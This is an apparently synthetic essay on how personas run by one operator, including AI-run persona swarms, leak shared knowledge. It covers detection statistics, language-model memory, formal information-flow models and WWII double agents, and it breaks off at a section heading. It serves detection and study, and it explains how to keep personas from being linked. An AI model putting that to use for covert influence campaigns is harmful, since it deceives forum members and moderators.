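# Knowledge leakage between personas run by one operator

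## How separate accounts reveal a common operator

An operator is a human, group or AI system that controls several accounts posing as different people. Each of these personas has its own name, history and account, and other forum members assume the personas are strangers to one another. Knowledge leaks between personas when what one says or does online depends on something that only the operator, or another of the operator's personas, had learned. Personas that an observer has tied to the same operator are called linked personas.

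AI matters here mainly because it makes personas easier to create and run. Schroeder, Cha and colleagues (2025), in *How malicious AI swarms can threaten democracy*, warn of a future in which a single adversary could operate thousands of AI personas, each with a lasting identity and memory. *Automated Disinformation and Malicious AI Swarms* (2026) distinguishes synthetic personas that people still direct from partly or fully autonomous swarms of AI agents, and finds no proof yet that anyone has widely deployed the fully autonomous kind. Both the directed personas and the swarms have an operator in the sense above.

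The usual word for such an account is sockpuppet, which has a narrow and a broad sense. IFTAS's *Sock Puppet*, a guide from a nonprofit that supports volunteer moderators, defines it narrowly as a fake account that helps create an illusion of consensus or popularity. *An Army of Me* (Kumar, Leskovec and colleagues, 2017), a study of nine comment communities, counts any account whose owner controls at least one other account. *Detecting Sockpuppetry on Wikipedia Using Meta-Learning* (Raszewski and De Kock, 2025) adds that the owner must at some point run the accounts at the same time, which excludes a person who returns under a new name after a ban. The broad sense is more useful for detection, since evidence usually shows that two accounts share an owner well before it shows why.

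An operator may have a harmless reason for keeping separate accounts. Wikipedia's sockpuppetry policy permits a second account for use on public computers, for running a bot, or for editing an article that would cause the editor trouble with family or at work. It forbids using two accounts in one discussion as if they were two people. Kumar and colleagues tried to separate deceptive from harmless cases by display name, and found 947 groups of sockpuppets with clearly different names, labeled "pretenders", and 403 with nearly identical ones. This method is crude, because someone who opens a second account for privacy will also choose a different name. Some Wikipedia editors keep separate accounts for their own safety when they work on politically contentious articles, and Raszewski and De Kock concede that their detector has no safeguard against exposing them.

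### Three accounts on a town forum

Suppose one operator runs three accounts, Ruth, Colin and Tess, on a small town's web forum, and all three oppose a new car park. Harold, a real baker, tells Ruth in a private message that he will close his shop in March. Two days later Colin, who has never exchanged messages with Harold, writes that nobody will need the parking "once the bakery goes in March". The three accounts also tend to post within the same few minutes, around nine in the evening, and they like and praise each other's posts. All three have described the council's plan as "a hat for a fish".

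Colin's remark is the knowledge trace. It suggests a common operator because the fact was private and the forum shows no way it could have passed from Harold to Colin. But Harold may have told his landlord, who told Colin in the pub, or an estate agent may have put a notice in the window. The strength of the evidence depends on how many people knew the fact and how many ways there were to find out. A repeated mistake is stronger evidence than a repeated truth. If Harold had mistyped the month and Colin repeated the wrong one, the notice in the window would no longer explain it. Hardly anyone can see this trace, though. Harold can if he reads Colin's post, but a moderator without access to private messages can't tell that the fact was private.

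Timing is far easier to observe, but it also more easily has innocent explanations. People in one town get home at similar hours, and many will post soon after the council publishes its minutes. Kumar and colleagues found that pairs of sockpuppets posted in the same discussion within fifteen minutes of each other 7.8 times on average, but pairs of ordinary users also did so 4.28 times. The selection method explains part of the gap, because the researchers identified sockpuppets as accounts that had posted from the same network address, in the same discussion, within fifteen minutes, at least three times.

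The evidence for mutual support is cleaner, because votes played no part in that selection rule. Pairs of sockpuppets voted on each other's posts 9.35 times on average, compared with 0.40 for ordinary pairs, though accounts that meet in more discussions also have more chances to vote. Friendship can innocently produce the same pattern. IFTAS warns moderators about cliques who always agree, newcomers who echo popular members to fit in, and people who care about a single issue and appear whenever it comes up. Schroeder and colleagues see the same problem at a larger scale, where genuine grassroots campaigns also arrive in bursts.

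The shared phrase "a hat for a fish" is odd enough to be interesting, but it might be a local saying, or Tess might have picked it up from Colin's posts. Two strangers who use the same chatbot to tidy their prose may also end up with the same phrases. Common phrases are very weak evidence. In one Wikipedia investigation that Raszewski and De Kock examined, the sockpuppets' edit notes typically gave just the name of the article section, but so did those of many innocent editors. The researchers' detector easily recognised the habit but could not tell the two groups apart.

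The odds from the four traces can't be multiplied as if the traces were independent when a single innocent fact could produce all of them. If Ruth and Colin were a real married couple, she would tell him about the bakery over dinner, they would both go online after the washing-up, they would like each other's posts, and the fish would be a household joke. Wikipedia asks such couples to disclose their connection, and it may count closely connected users with the same objectives as one user. The site's Arbitration Committee decided in 2005 that when nobody can tell whether a party is one user with sockpuppets or several users with similar habits, it may treat them as one user with sockpuppets. This can end a dispute without establishing who runs the accounts.

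### Why a good test can accuse mostly innocent people

Detectors of coordinated accounts generally look for similarity that would be unlikely among independent users. The more independent users there are, the more unlikely the similarity must be to count as evidence, because more of them will match by chance.

Suppose the town forum has 1,000 accounts, which make 499,500 possible pairs. If 50 of those pairs share an operator, the base rate is about one in 10,000. This is how common links are before anyone considers evidence about a particular pair. Suppose also that the moderator has a test that catches 90% of linked pairs and wrongly flags only 1% of the others. It flags 45 of the 50 linked pairs, along with about 4,995 unlinked ones. Its recall, the share of linked pairs that it finds, is 90%. Its precision, the share of flagged pairs that are actually linked, is 45 out of 5,040, or under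 1%.

In symbols, with base rate π, recall s and false-alarm rate q:

precision = πs / (πs + (1 − π)q)

When π is tiny, false alarms far outnumber correct flags unless q is about as tiny. Cutting the false-alarm rate to one in a thousand still leaves some 499 wrong flags beside the 45 right ones, a precision of 8%. For half of the moderator's flags to be right, the rate would have to fall to roughly one in 11,000. Stefan Axelsson described this problem for computer intrusion alarms in 2000. Erbacher (2022), in *Base-Rate Fallacy Redux and a Deep Dive Review in Cybersecurity*, found that most machine-learning detectors in that field still had false-alarm rates of around one in a hundred, and only rare exceptions reached one in a thousand.

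A moderator could demand more matching details before flagging anyone. *The Probabilistic Foundations of Surveillance Failure* (2025) shows that false alarms drop very quickly as the required number of matches rises, but once that number exceeds what a true target typically has, the test also starts to miss true targets. Testing fewer pairs is often the better remedy. If the moderator looks only at 100 pairs that members have complained about, and 20 of those really are linked, the original test flags 18 correctly and about one wrongly, which raises its precision to around 95%. Wikipedia's policy has a similar effect, though its stated concern is privacy. The few editors who can look up which accounts share a network address may do so only with good cause specific to the account.

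Real data can look a lot like the example. *Domain-based Latent Personal Analysis and its use for impersonation detection* (2020) compares the word use of 3,969 social media users, which gives 7,874,496 pairs. The strictest of its four thresholds flags 0.279% of them as suspected sockpuppets. That is 21,996 pairs, or an average of eleven partners per account. The researchers checked a random sample of flagged users by hand and found personal details that supported a common owner, but it seems unlikely that this would hold for all 21,996 pairs.

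Checking by hand in this way is a search for ground truth, meaning independent knowledge of which accounts share an operator. Measuring precision and recall requires ground truth, which is scarce. The communities that Kumar and colleagues studied had no labels, so the researchers built their own from network addresses and timing. Using a deliberately cautious rule, they found 3,656 sockpuppets among 2,897,847 users, about one in 800. The real figure is presumably higher, but nobody knows by how much. *Thinking Taxonomically about Fake Accounts* (2020) notes that even the platforms do not know how common fake accounts are, and that some researchers set the base rate arbitrarily.

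Published precision scores therefore need adjusting for how common sockpuppets are where the detector will be used. Raszewski and De Kock report a precision of 69% and a recall of 71% on a collection in which sockpuppets made about a third of the edits. They chose that share because the true ratio would be too extreme for a model to learn from. Their figures imply a false-alarm rate of roughly 16%. If sockpuppets made one edit in a hundred, the same detector's precision would be about 4%. Raszewski and De Kock instead offer the detector as extra evidence in investigations that people run, partly because they think punishing an innocent editor is worse than missing a guilty one.

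### Weights, context and memory

If the operator is a language model, it is often possible to say exactly where the fact about the bakery is stored and how it got from Ruth's conversation into Colin's post, which nobody can do for a human operator.

A language model is a program that predicts how a text will continue. Its weights are the numbers, usually billions of them, that developers adjust during training. *The Persona Selection Model* (Marks, Lindsey and Olah, 2026) describes pre-training on a huge body of documents, followed by post-training, which adjusts the model's answers towards what its developers prefer. Once a company deploys a frontier model, the weights stay fixed and nothing a user types in a chat alters them, as Transformer's *Teaching AI to learn* explains. *Role-Play with Large Language Models* (Shanahan, McDonell and Reynolds, 2023) gives the example of a model trained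 before Argentina won the 2022 football World Cup. Without newer information, it may well name France as the champions.

Newer information has to come through the context, which is all the text the model receives before it produces the next word, including instructions, the conversation so far, and any documents someone has added. The model produces a word or part of a word, the software appends it to the context, and the process repeats. Harold's message to Ruth is not in the weights, so the model can use it next week only if a person or program puts it into the context again.

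The context also largely determines who seems to be speaking. If it contains a description of Ruth and a few of her old posts, the model will most likely write another post in Ruth's manner. If it contains Colin's material instead, the same weights will produce a post in Colin's manner. Shanahan and colleagues call the model a simulator that can play an endless number of characters. Marks and colleagues compare it to an author, using the example of a short story that a model completed, in which Linda asks her former colleague David to recommend her for a job without knowing that he wants it himself. To write that story, the model has to track what Linda does not know. But David's secret is in the context, and only the model's skill prevents it from appearing in what Linda says.

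A persona active for months has more history than the context can usefully hold, so operators of AI agents generally add a memory store, a collection of notes outside the model. Retrieval selects the relevant notes and copies them into the context. *AI Meets Brain* (2025) also divides model memory into weights, context and external store. According to *Route to Remember* (Fang, Yin and colleagues, 2026), the memory of agents in commercial use is almost entirely stored text.

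In *Generative Agents* (2023), researchers used a single model, a version of ChatGPT, to run 25 inhabitants of a simulated town, each with a separate memory store. When a character had to act, the software scored each of its notes for recency (a value that decays by a factor of 0.995 per game hour), importance (the model's own rating from 1 to 10), and relevance to the situation. It scaled the three scores to the same range, added them, and put as many of the highest-scoring notes into the context as would fit.

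At the start, only the candidate knew he was running for mayor, and only the host knew about the Valentine's Day party she was planning. After two simulated days, eight characters knew about the candidacy and thirteen about the party. The researchers traced each of these claims to a specific conversation in the character's own memory store, so nobody had learned the news merely by sharing a model with someone who knew it. However, one character did draw on knowledge in the model's weights, describing a neighbour named Adam Smith as the economist who wrote *The Wealth of Nations*.

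The same distinction applies to the town forum. Everyone who uses a given model draws on the same weights, so if Colin and Tess both know about Adam Smith, or both think France are the world champions, this may hint that a model wrote their posts but is little evidence that they share an operator. The operation learned about the bakery after the model was trained, from one message to one persona, so the fact can reach Colin's post only if someone or something passes it on. If all three personas retrieve from one store, this can happen without anybody intending it.

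The boundary is less clear when an operator trains new facts into the weights. Fang and colleagues do this for AI assistants, with a small set of additional weights for each user. On a test of long-term memory, their method answered 59.9% of questions correctly, against 47.8% for a system that retrieves stored text. But it was poor at detecting when it had never received a fact, and tended to make up an answer instead. Trained-in memory is also harder to audit. In their survey *Learning to Remember*, Han, Yu and colleagues (2026) rate external stores as the best support for recording where a memory came from, who may use it and when someone deleted it, and memory inside the model as the worst. With an external store, an investigator who obtained the operation's files could at least look up which notes were available to Colin. Whether he used Ruth's notes is a stricter question, because the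 answer depends on whether he would have written the same post if Harold had never told her.

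## What it would take for each persona to know only what it has learned

Colin's remark about the bakery is not a leak if he would have made it knowing only what he himself had learned. Since the 1970s, computer scientists working on military and commercial secrecy have tried to define this condition precisely, and most of their definitions fit personas well.

On any given day, Colin may know public facts that he could have come across, such as the council's minutes or a notice in a shop window. He may know what people have told him, privately or in replies to his posts. He may also know whatever follows from these. If Pub(t) stands for the public facts he could have met by time t, and Own(t) for his own conversations up to then, his permitted knowledge is

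K(t) = Cn(Pub(t) ∪ Own(t))

where ∪ joins the two collections and Cn means "everything that follows from". This is an upper limit. Nobody reads every set of minutes and draws every possible conclusion, and a forum member who seemed to would look odd for that reason alone.

A knowledge leak occurs when Colin's behaviour depends on anything the operator knows beyond K(t). Shared knowledge alone is not a leak. If Ruth and Colin have both read the minutes, they share a fact that neither got from the other. McLean's *Security Models and Information Flow* makes this distinction between the flow of information and the sharing of it.

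Dependence also catches a case that K(t) misses. Once the operator knows that the bakery is closing, they can often easily find public hints that could have led Colin to the same conclusion, such as Harold no longer advertising for a Saturday assistant. The conclusion is then within what Colin may know, but he would never have looked for it if Harold hadn't written to Ruth.

### Noninterference

Goguen and Meseguer gave the standard formal version of this idea in *Security Policies and Security Models* (1982). They treat a system as a machine that starts in a fixed state, receives commands from its users one after another, and shows each user some output. One group of users does not interfere with another if nothing the first group does affects what the second group sees.

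Let w be a whole sequence of commands, and out(w, u) what user u sees at the end of it. Let w − G be the same sequence with every command from group G deleted. Then G does not interfere with group H if

out(w, u) = out(w − G, u) for every w and every u in H.

For the town forum, the machine is the whole operation, which can be a person at a desk, since Goguen and Meseguer say that their approach applies even to entirely manual systems. The inputs are everything that reaches the operation, including Harold's message, the minutes and other people's posts. The output to watch is Colin's posts, which should stay exactly the same if someone deletes Ruth's and Tess's private messages from the history.

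The public posts have to stay in the history, because Colin may read Ruth's posts like any other member. If Ruth had announced the closure on the forum, he could repeat it. Goguen and Meseguer allow for this with a policy they call channel control, under which two groups may affect each other only through a named channel, which here is the public forum. They also don't assume that permission to influence passes along a chain, so Harold may influence Ruth, and Ruth's posts may influence Colin, without Harold's private message being allowed to reach Colin.

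Language model software usually picks words with some randomness, so Colin's posts could differ between two runs even with identical inputs. The probability of each post he might write therefore has to stay the same, rather than the posts themselves.

Noninterference is hard to check from outside. A moderator sees only what happened and can't compare it with what would have happened if Harold had kept his news to himself. An investigator with the operation's files and the same model could rerun Wednesday evening many times with and without the message and compare the results. A clear difference would prove a leak. Finding no difference would rule out a leak only for that evening, because noninterference has to hold for every possible history.

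The condition also doesn't count anything the operator built in at the start as interference, because both histories start from the same initial state. If the operator's original instructions contained the phrase "a hat for a fish", all three personas could repeat it for months and still satisfy the condition, even though the phrase would help a moderator link them.

### Rules about who may read what

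Older security models set rules for access instead of comparing histories. The best known is the one that Bell and LaPadula (1973) introduced in *Secure Computer Systems* for systems holding classified material. Every user and every file has a level, such as Secret or Top Secret, and Rushby (1986), in *The Bell and La Padula Security Model*, restates the two main rules in modern notation. Leaving aside his distinction between a user's maximum and current level, they are roughly:

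- to read a file, level(user) ≥ level(file)
- to write to a file, level(file) ≥ level(user)

The second rule stops someone from copying a secret into a less secret file. Not all levels have to be ranked against each other, so Ruth, Colin and Tess could each have a separate compartment, with none above another and the public record below all three. Whatever writes Colin's posts could then read the minutes and Colin's notes, but not Ruth's.

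This captures the simplest part of the problem, a fixed boundary between stores of notes, but the writing rule fits personas badly. The forum is at the public level, so a writer working at the level of Ruth's private notes could not post there. Bell (1974), in a later volume of *Secure Computer Systems*, exempted certain trusted users from the rule if somebody first showed that they would not pass secrets down. Exempting the writer of Ruth's posts would not harm the separation if that writer had read only Ruth's notes, but it would remove the protection if the same writer served all three personas.

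*The Chinese Wall Security Policy* (Brewer and Nash, 1989) describes a different rule, taken from finance, for analysts who advise competing companies. A new analyst may open the files of any oil company. After opening one, the analyst may not open a rival's, but may still open a bank's. The system keeps a table of who has read what and checks each request against it.

The three personas' notes would be like the files of three rival companies. Brewer and Nash prove that a group of rival companies needs at least as many readers as it has companies, so three personas need at least three readers. Applied to the personas, their model bars a reader who has seen one persona's notes from reading the others', a restriction missing from Bell and LaPadula's fixed levels.

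Brewer and Nash insist that the reader is the human being, not the program, because otherwise an analyst could get around the wall by opening a second program. By that standard, a person who plays all three personas breaks the wall on the first evening and cannot repair it, because people can't unlearn what they have read at will. Two separate runs of a language model could count as two readers, because they share only the fixed weights. This gives an AI operator an advantage over a human one, but any shared notes would cancel it.

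Blocking indirect leaks makes the wall much more restrictive. Suppose one analyst reads an oil company's file and copies a figure into a bank's file, where an analyst who works for the rival oil company finds it. To prevent this, Brewer and Nash forbid anyone to write in one company's file while able to read another's undisguised information. Kessler (1992) points out in *On the Chinese Wall Model* that this rule lets a user write to only one object, and only early in the system's life. Disguised information may circulate freely, but Brewer and Nash simply assume that an adequate disguise is possible. In a town with four shops near the square, a note that "a shop near the square is closing" still narrows the possibilities to four.

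### What a provenance record has to hold

All of these rules need to know where each remembered fact came from. A provenance record is a note attached to the fact that gives the persona who learned it, the source, the time, and whether the fact was public. Suppose Harold wrote to Ruth on Monday, Colin posted on Wednesday, and a notice went up in the bakery window on Friday. The records might look like this:

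| Fact | Persona | Source | Learned | Public? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The car park will have 60 spaces | Ruth | Council minutes | Monday | Yes, since the previous week |
| The bakery will close in March | Ruth | Private message from Harold | Monday | No |
| The car park will have 60 spaces | Colin | Council minutes | Tuesday | Yes, since the previous week |
| The bakery will close in March | Colin | Notice in the window | Friday | Yes, since Friday |

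On Wednesday, the only record of the closure is Ruth's, and it is private, so Colin's post has no permitted source. If the records didn't include times, Friday's notice would seem to be a permitted source for the post. They also need to include sources, because otherwise nobody could tell whether Colin had learned the news himself or someone had copied Ruth's note into his memory. If his landlord had told him on Tuesday, that would need its own record.

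*A Survey on Long-Term Memory Security in LLM Agents* (Lin, Hao and colleagues, 2026) proposes similar fields for AI memory in general: who supplied an entry, who may use it, which version it is, and its full lineage through any summaries and mergers. It treats a record as complete only if an auditor can trace it to the original events.

Such records can serve quite different rules. Liu (2026), in *Authorization Before Context*, describes a personal assistant that talks to several people on its owner's behalf. Each memory carries an audience, the set of people present when the assistant recorded it. The software puts the memory into the model's context only if everyone in the current conversation belongs to that audience:

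V(C) ⊆ Aud(F)

where V(C) is the set of people who can see conversation C, and Aud(F) is the audience of fact F. This protects Harold's confidence well. If he told only Ruth, the fact cannot enter a conversation that anyone else can see.

But Liu's rule concerns what the audience may hear, not what a particular persona would plausibly say. Everyone is in the audience on a public forum, so the rule would limit Colin to public facts there and stop him from repeating anything private his own landlord told him. Real people often repeat such things. An operation could therefore follow Liu's rule and still give Colin strangely few private sources. It could also break the rule by letting him gossip freely, without leaking anything between personas.

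Liu also leaves open what to do when several people learn the same fact independently. Merging their records would mean judging whether two differently worded notes describe the same fact. A wrong judgement would release a secret, so Liu prefers to withhold too much.

### Inferences, late publication and summaries

Some facts have no single source to record. Suppose the council's papers mention that one of the four tenants near the square has given notice, without naming the tenant, and Harold has told Ruth that he is closing the bakery. Together, these suggest that the other three shops are staying, and Colin posts that "at least the butcher isn't going anywhere". Colin hasn't mentioned the bakery, and nobody has told any persona about the butcher.

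The conclusion must inherit the restrictions on every premise behind it. Colin may draw it only if he could reach it from permitted facts alone, for instance because the butcher had just announced a new lease. Goguen and Meseguer explicitly leave out cases where people infer secrets from information they are allowed to have. That omission matters less for personas than it would in an army, because Colin may infer the closure from public hints. The problem is mixing permitted and forbidden premises, which an operator who thinks about all three accounts at once may do without noticing.

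After the notice goes up on Friday, Colin may mention the closure, but this does not excuse his post on Wednesday. Goguen and Meseguer's conditional noninterference can express the difference, because it lets a restriction apply or lapse depending on what has happened so far. A memory store that simply changed the fact's label from private to public would destroy the evidence that the fact was still private on Wednesday. Brewer and Nash make a related complaint about Bell and LaPadula's model, whose fixed levels contain no history of what each analyst has read. If an analyst falls ill, the levels don't show whether a colleague may safely take over.

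Even on Friday, Colin can know only what was in the notice, and only if he could have seen it. If he adds that Harold is moving in with his sister, which Harold told only Ruth, then Ruth's knowledge has leaked again. If he posts within a minute of the notice going up, he may be allowed to know the news and still act as though he had been waiting for it.

Summaries are the hardest of these cases. AI agents condense their notes to save space, and a week of the operation's conversations might become "trade near the square is falling, so demand for parking will drop by spring". Part of this comes from the minutes and part from Harold, but the sentence doesn't show which part is which. It may also sound more certain than its sources. Lin and colleagues warn that a summariser can turn a tentative remark into an apparent fact, so "I'm thinking of closing" could become "the bakery is closing".

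Liu met this problem in a store that combined facts from different audiences into a single description. The software had no record for each part, so it could not check the description and withheld all of it from everyone except the owner. This is safe, but it hides facts even from the audiences they came from. Lin and colleagues report an experiment with LinEra, a system that records everything the model could see when it wrote each memory and erases the memory if any of those sources is deleted. Deleting 1% of the turns in ten long conversations erased 73.0% of the derived memories when the model had summarised whole sessions, and 3.8% when it had summarised four turns at a time.

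That experiment tested deletion, but the same entanglement would affect attempts to keep personas separate. If Colin may not use any summary influenced by Ruth's private messages, a few of those messages could make most of a shared memory unavailable to him. An operation that relaxed the rule to keep the memory useful would no longer know what Colin had learned.

### Leaks through a planner

Suppose every persona's store holds only what that persona should know. Colin's contains his own conversations and public facts, with complete records, and the model that writes his posts has never seen Harold's message. Knowledge can still leak if something other than that model decides when and where Colin speaks.

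This central planner may be the human operator or another AI model, and it has seen everything. On Wednesday it sends Colin to a quiet discussion about parking near the square and has him argue, using only the published figures, that demand may fall. Every sentence he writes has a permitted source, but he wouldn't have joined that discussion that evening if Harold had not written to Ruth.

Security researchers found the same weakness in Bell and La Padula's rules. Rushby describes a program that is allowed to read a secret file. It then opens some harmless files and leaves others closed, in a pattern that encodes the secret. It gives up its access to the secret file, drops to the lower security level, checks which harmless files are open, and writes the secret down there. Each step obeys the rules, because they protect what Bell and La Padula called "information containers rather than [...]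 the information itself".

Sending Colin to one of eight discussions on one of four evenings is a choice among 32 options, so it can convey up to log₂ 32 = 5 bits. That is enough to encode the month in which a shop will close, which takes about 3.6 bits. Nobody reading the forum would decode a month from a single visit, but over a year readers might notice that Colin keeps turning up just before news breaks about people who confide in Ruth.

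Noninterference covers this leak if output is defined broadly enough. If output includes only the words of Colin's posts, separate memories may be enough. If it also includes which persona speaks, in which discussion, when and in reply to whom, the planner has to make those choices without the other personas' private information. A timetable fixed before Harold wrote would satisfy noninterference, since it could not depend on his message. It could still make all three accounts post at nine in the evening, which is a coordination signal, meaning a similarity that is unlikely among unrelated users.

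### Leaks through silence

The output also has to include the posts Colin doesn't write. Suppose he often recommends the bakery to newcomers but stops on the Monday when Harold writes to Ruth. He has written nothing revealing, but his behaviour has changed because of something he could not know.

A crude safeguard could cause this. If software blocked every mention of the bakery in Colin's drafts until the news became public, he would stop mentioning it as soon as the secret existed. An example from Goguen and Meseguer shows what real ignorance requires. If commands that create or change a certain file must not affect a user, and the file did not exist at the start, the system must always tell that user that the file doesn't exist, whatever has happened since. Colin would likewise have to keep recommending the bakery, even though the operator knows it is about to close.

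Liu's system follows the same principle when it looks up a person or thing in memory. It returns the same "not found" reply whether the entry is missing or forbidden, because a distinct refusal would reveal that the entry exists. Similarly, a persona that declines to discuss the bakery suggests that he knows something about it. Asking Harold about a birthday cake for April would be a safer way to show ignorance.

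Personas can also stand out because they never contradict one another. Suppose Ruth misreads the minutes and writes that the car park will have 600 spaces. Colin, who has read them too and freely corrects other members, doesn't correct her. One such omission is weak evidence that the same person runs both accounts. If two ordinary members would disagree in a tenth of the discussions they share, the chance that they never disagree in 30 discussions is 0.9³⁰, or about 4%. If they are like-minded friends who disagree in only one discussion in fifty, it is about 55%. These calculations assume that each discussion is independent, which makes the evidence look stronger than it is, and a moderator rarely knows which rate applies.

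The operator may have told every persona at the start to support the others. In that case, no private message affects this silence, so noninterference holds and the silence is not a knowledge leak.

### The price of full separation

Controlling all three personas may seem pointless if none can act on what another has learned. Research on covert networks gives this argument some support. In 2007, Carlo Morselli and colleagues compared drug traffickers with the September 11 hijackers and described what they called the efficiency/security trade-off. They argued that traffickers accept more contact between members because they have to do business regularly, while terrorists can wait longer and put security first.

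*The influence of secrecy on the communication structure of covert networks* (Lindelauf, Borm and Hamers, 2009) expresses the dilemma mathematically, and *A review of mechanistic and data-driven models of terrorism and radicalization* (2019) sets out the mathematics in full. Their measure of communication, I, is higher when messages need fewer steps to get from one member to another. It is 1 if everyone is in direct contact and 0 if some members cannot reach others at all. Their measure of secrecy, S, is the share of the network expected to stay hidden after the authorities identify one member. The best structure has the highest product I × S.

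In the simplest version, all n members are equally likely to be caught, and each of a caught member's contacts comes to light with probability p. For two basic structures the product works out as

everyone in contact: (n − 1)(1 − p)/n

one central member: (n − 2p)/(2n)

The two scores are equal when p is one half, for any network with more than two members. With ten members and p = 0.2, full contact scores 0.72 and the central structure scores 0.48. With p = 0.8, the scores are 0.18 and 0.42. Ten members with no contact score zero, however well hidden they are, because I is zero.

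Complete separation can still be useful, although that last result, taken literally, implies that it is worthless. The model assumes that a network achieves things only through communication among its members, and personas don't entirely depend on this. The operator can give Ruth, Colin and Tess their opposition to the car park at the start. They can then answer each other in public as strangers would, and the council still sees three objectors when there is only one.

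Separation also does not stop the operator from learning. Noninterference can hold in only one direction, and Goguen and Meseguer call users "invisible" if they can see others without affecting what those others see. An operator could read Harold's message, and everyone else's, without any leak between personas, as long as none of it influenced what the other personas did.

Ruth and Colin also lack one reason that human conspirators have to share information, because they have no need to trust each other. Baccara and Bar-Isaac (2008) argue in *How to organize crime* that sharing information widely makes a criminal organisation more efficient partly by building trust, but also exposes it more to the police.

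The operator does lose the ability to act through one persona on news that another has received privately. Colin cannot use Harold's plans. Tess cannot prepare for a question that a moderator has just put privately to Ruth. Nobody can stop Ruth and Tess from making the same point in the same hour, unless one of them sees the other's post. So the argument is right about this benefit of common control, but too strong as a claim about all of them.

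Covert networks of people can also reduce their risk by spreading contacts more evenly among members, an option a single operator lacks. Lindelauf and colleagues find that when members with more contacts are more likely to be caught, rings and wheels, which spread contacts this way, do better than a simple star. An operator can keep personas apart but still controls them all from one place. Crossley, in *Strengths and vulnerabilities*, notes the same weakness in human networks built around a hub, where communication always leads back to the centre.

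Real networks do not follow the mathematics closely. Crossley stresses that their structures vary greatly and that people find it hard to impose a plan on them. In the early 1970s the Provisional IRA tried to organise itself into cells, but members of different cells often already knew each other. According to *A review of mechanistic and data-driven models of terrorism and radicalization*, the groups behind attacks in South East Asia and Madrid became more densely connected as they prepared, and seem to have done little to rearrange themselves for secrecy. One explanation it reports is that groups that feel safe don't put effort into hiding because it would distract them from the attack.

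Persona operators may behave differently, since software can enforce boundaries that friends and cousins won't. But they face the same temptation. Harold's news is most useful to the campaign against the car park in the days before the council votes, when hardly anyone else knows it, which is also when a remark about it from Colin would be hardest to explain.

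## Historical records of operators who ran many invented people

During the Second World War, the British Security Service, MI5, ran double agents, supposed German spies who sent their employers only what British officials had approved. MI5 had to keep dozens of invented lives consistent, because those employers had good reason to check them. *The Double-Cross System in the War of 1939 to 1945* (Masterman, 1972) is an insider's history of this work. Masterman wrote it as a secret report in 1945, after chairing the committee that coordinated the agents.

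Juan Pujol, a Spaniard whom MI5 code-named Garbo, ran the largest cast. In July 1941 he was in Lisbon, although German intelligence believed it had sent him to England. He wrote his reports using a guidebook, a map and an out-of-date railway timetable, and credited some of them to invented sub-agents in Glasgow, Liverpool and the west of England. In April 1942 MI5 brought him to Britain, where he worked with Tomás Harris, a Spanish-speaking case officer. The cast grew quickly, and The National Archives' *Double Agent Operations* mentions imaginary agents reporting from as far away as North Africa and Canada.

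Sources differ on how many people Garbo invented. MI5's *Agent GARBO* quotes Harris's figure of 27 characters, while another MI5 history of the war gives 28. Masterman counts fourteen active agents and eleven useful contacts by the spring of 1944. The total probably depends on the date and on who counts as an agent.

### Working out what an invented agent could know

In Lisbon, Pujol knew too little about Britain to make his reports accurate. He could not convert pence into shillings, so he got his sub-agents' expense claims wrong, and he wrote that men in Glasgow would do anything for a litre of wine. Thames & Hudson's *GARBO* (2026), an extract from a book on the MI5 archive, notes that his German handlers seem to have missed the mistake about wine. British codebreakers, who were reading German messages about him, noticed how many of his claims were false because they knew Britain, while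 the Germans were paying him because they couldn't see it for themselves.

Once he joined MI5, the danger was the opposite, because his operators now knew far more than any of his agents should. Masterman describes a method MI5 used for double agents in general, which did not require anyone to forget what they knew. If the Germans asked an agent about factories in Wolverhampton, MI5 sent him or a substitute there to find out what he could without getting caught. Officials decided only afterwards how much of his report the enemy could have. They might strike out three-quarters of a report on an airfield, and MI5 then had to invent something to fill the gap and get that approved too.

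Starting from MI5's own files and deleting the secrets would have been quicker, but it could easily have produced an agent who noticed the same things MI5 already knew about.

To seem realistically ignorant, a double agent sometimes had to be wrong. On 18 October 1942, three weeks before the Allies landed in North Africa, the Germans asked a double agent called Dragonfly whether the Allies were preparing an operation in the Atlantic or Africa. He replied that several soldiers expected an attack on northern France, and that there was some newspaper talk about Dakar. This suited the Allied cover plan, and Masterman thought it did Dragonfly no harm either. The troops didn't know where they were going, so a man in his position ought to have been as mistaken as everyone else.

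MI5's files served as provenance records, holding every message an agent had sent and the conversations, journeys and actions that supposedly lay behind each one. Masterman points out that a lone spy is unlikely to forget what he has reported, but an office full of people easily can. Two officers filed and analysed the traffic. About five case officers tried to live their agents' lives with them, and Masterman thought each should preferably handle one important case at a time, and two at most. Garbo's affairs filled more than fifty volumes. Masterman admits that MI5 kept too much, and that the essentials of a case could get lost among the other papers.

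The committee that Masterman chaired met 226 times, roughly once a week. Its jobs included stopping agents from contradicting each other on plain facts while also keeping their reports from looking too alike. Masterman thought a deception was safer if it reached the Germans in pieces, through several agents, than if it all came from one.

Garbo's sub-agents had an easier task than Ruth, Colin and Tess, because they did not pose as strangers. The Germans knew that they all worked for Pujol, and although some of the sub-agents wrote to them directly, the Germans sent their replies and questions through him. If the same phrase or fact turned up in two sub-agents' reports, there was an obvious innocent explanation. On 9 June 1944, three days after the Normandy landings, Pujol even told the Germans that he had conferred with all his agents, and sent their joint conclusion that the main attack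 was still to come near Calais. MI5's separate double agents are a closer parallel to forum personas, because they were supposed to be independent of one another. MI5 kept them apart as far as it could, so that if one was exposed the rest would not be, but the Germans sometimes gave one agent another's address as a source of emergency money.

### The Liverpool agent's death

Pujol attributed a report of a large convoy bound for Malta to his invented Liverpool agent. The convoy did not exist, but the Germans went to great trouble preparing to intercept it. By the autumn of 1942 there were real ships to see in Liverpool, because the Allies were about to invade North Africa. If the agent didn't report them, the Germans might later wonder how he had missed them.

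Pujol and Harris gave the invented agent a lingering illness, and his reports stopped. Pujol then told the Germans that he had hurried north and that the man had died. MI5 placed a death notice in the *Liverpool Daily Post* and made sure the Germans received it. The Germans sent their sympathy to the widow and later agreed to pay her a pension.

Unlike Colin, the Liverpool agent could plausibly have learned more than his operators were willing to reveal, so they changed his circumstances to explain his silence. The newspaper notice helped because it came from outside Pujol's own reports, though it was evidence only that someone had paid for it.

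The illness was itself a leak by the strict test of noninterference, because the agent would have stayed healthy if MI5 had not known of an invasion. A single illness revealed very little, but if agents in British ports had regularly fallen ill before convoys sailed, a careful reader in Berlin could have treated each new illness as a warning.

Another of Garbo's invented agents, on the River Clyde, did report a convoy leaving for the same invasion, with its ships painted in Mediterranean camouflage. His letter was postmarked before the landings, but British intelligence held it back until it was useless. The Germans replied that they were sorry it had arrived too late, but that his last reports had been "magnificent". The agent still appeared to know what a real observer on the Clyde would have known, and the delay seemed to be the fault of the post.

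### Why the Germans kept believing

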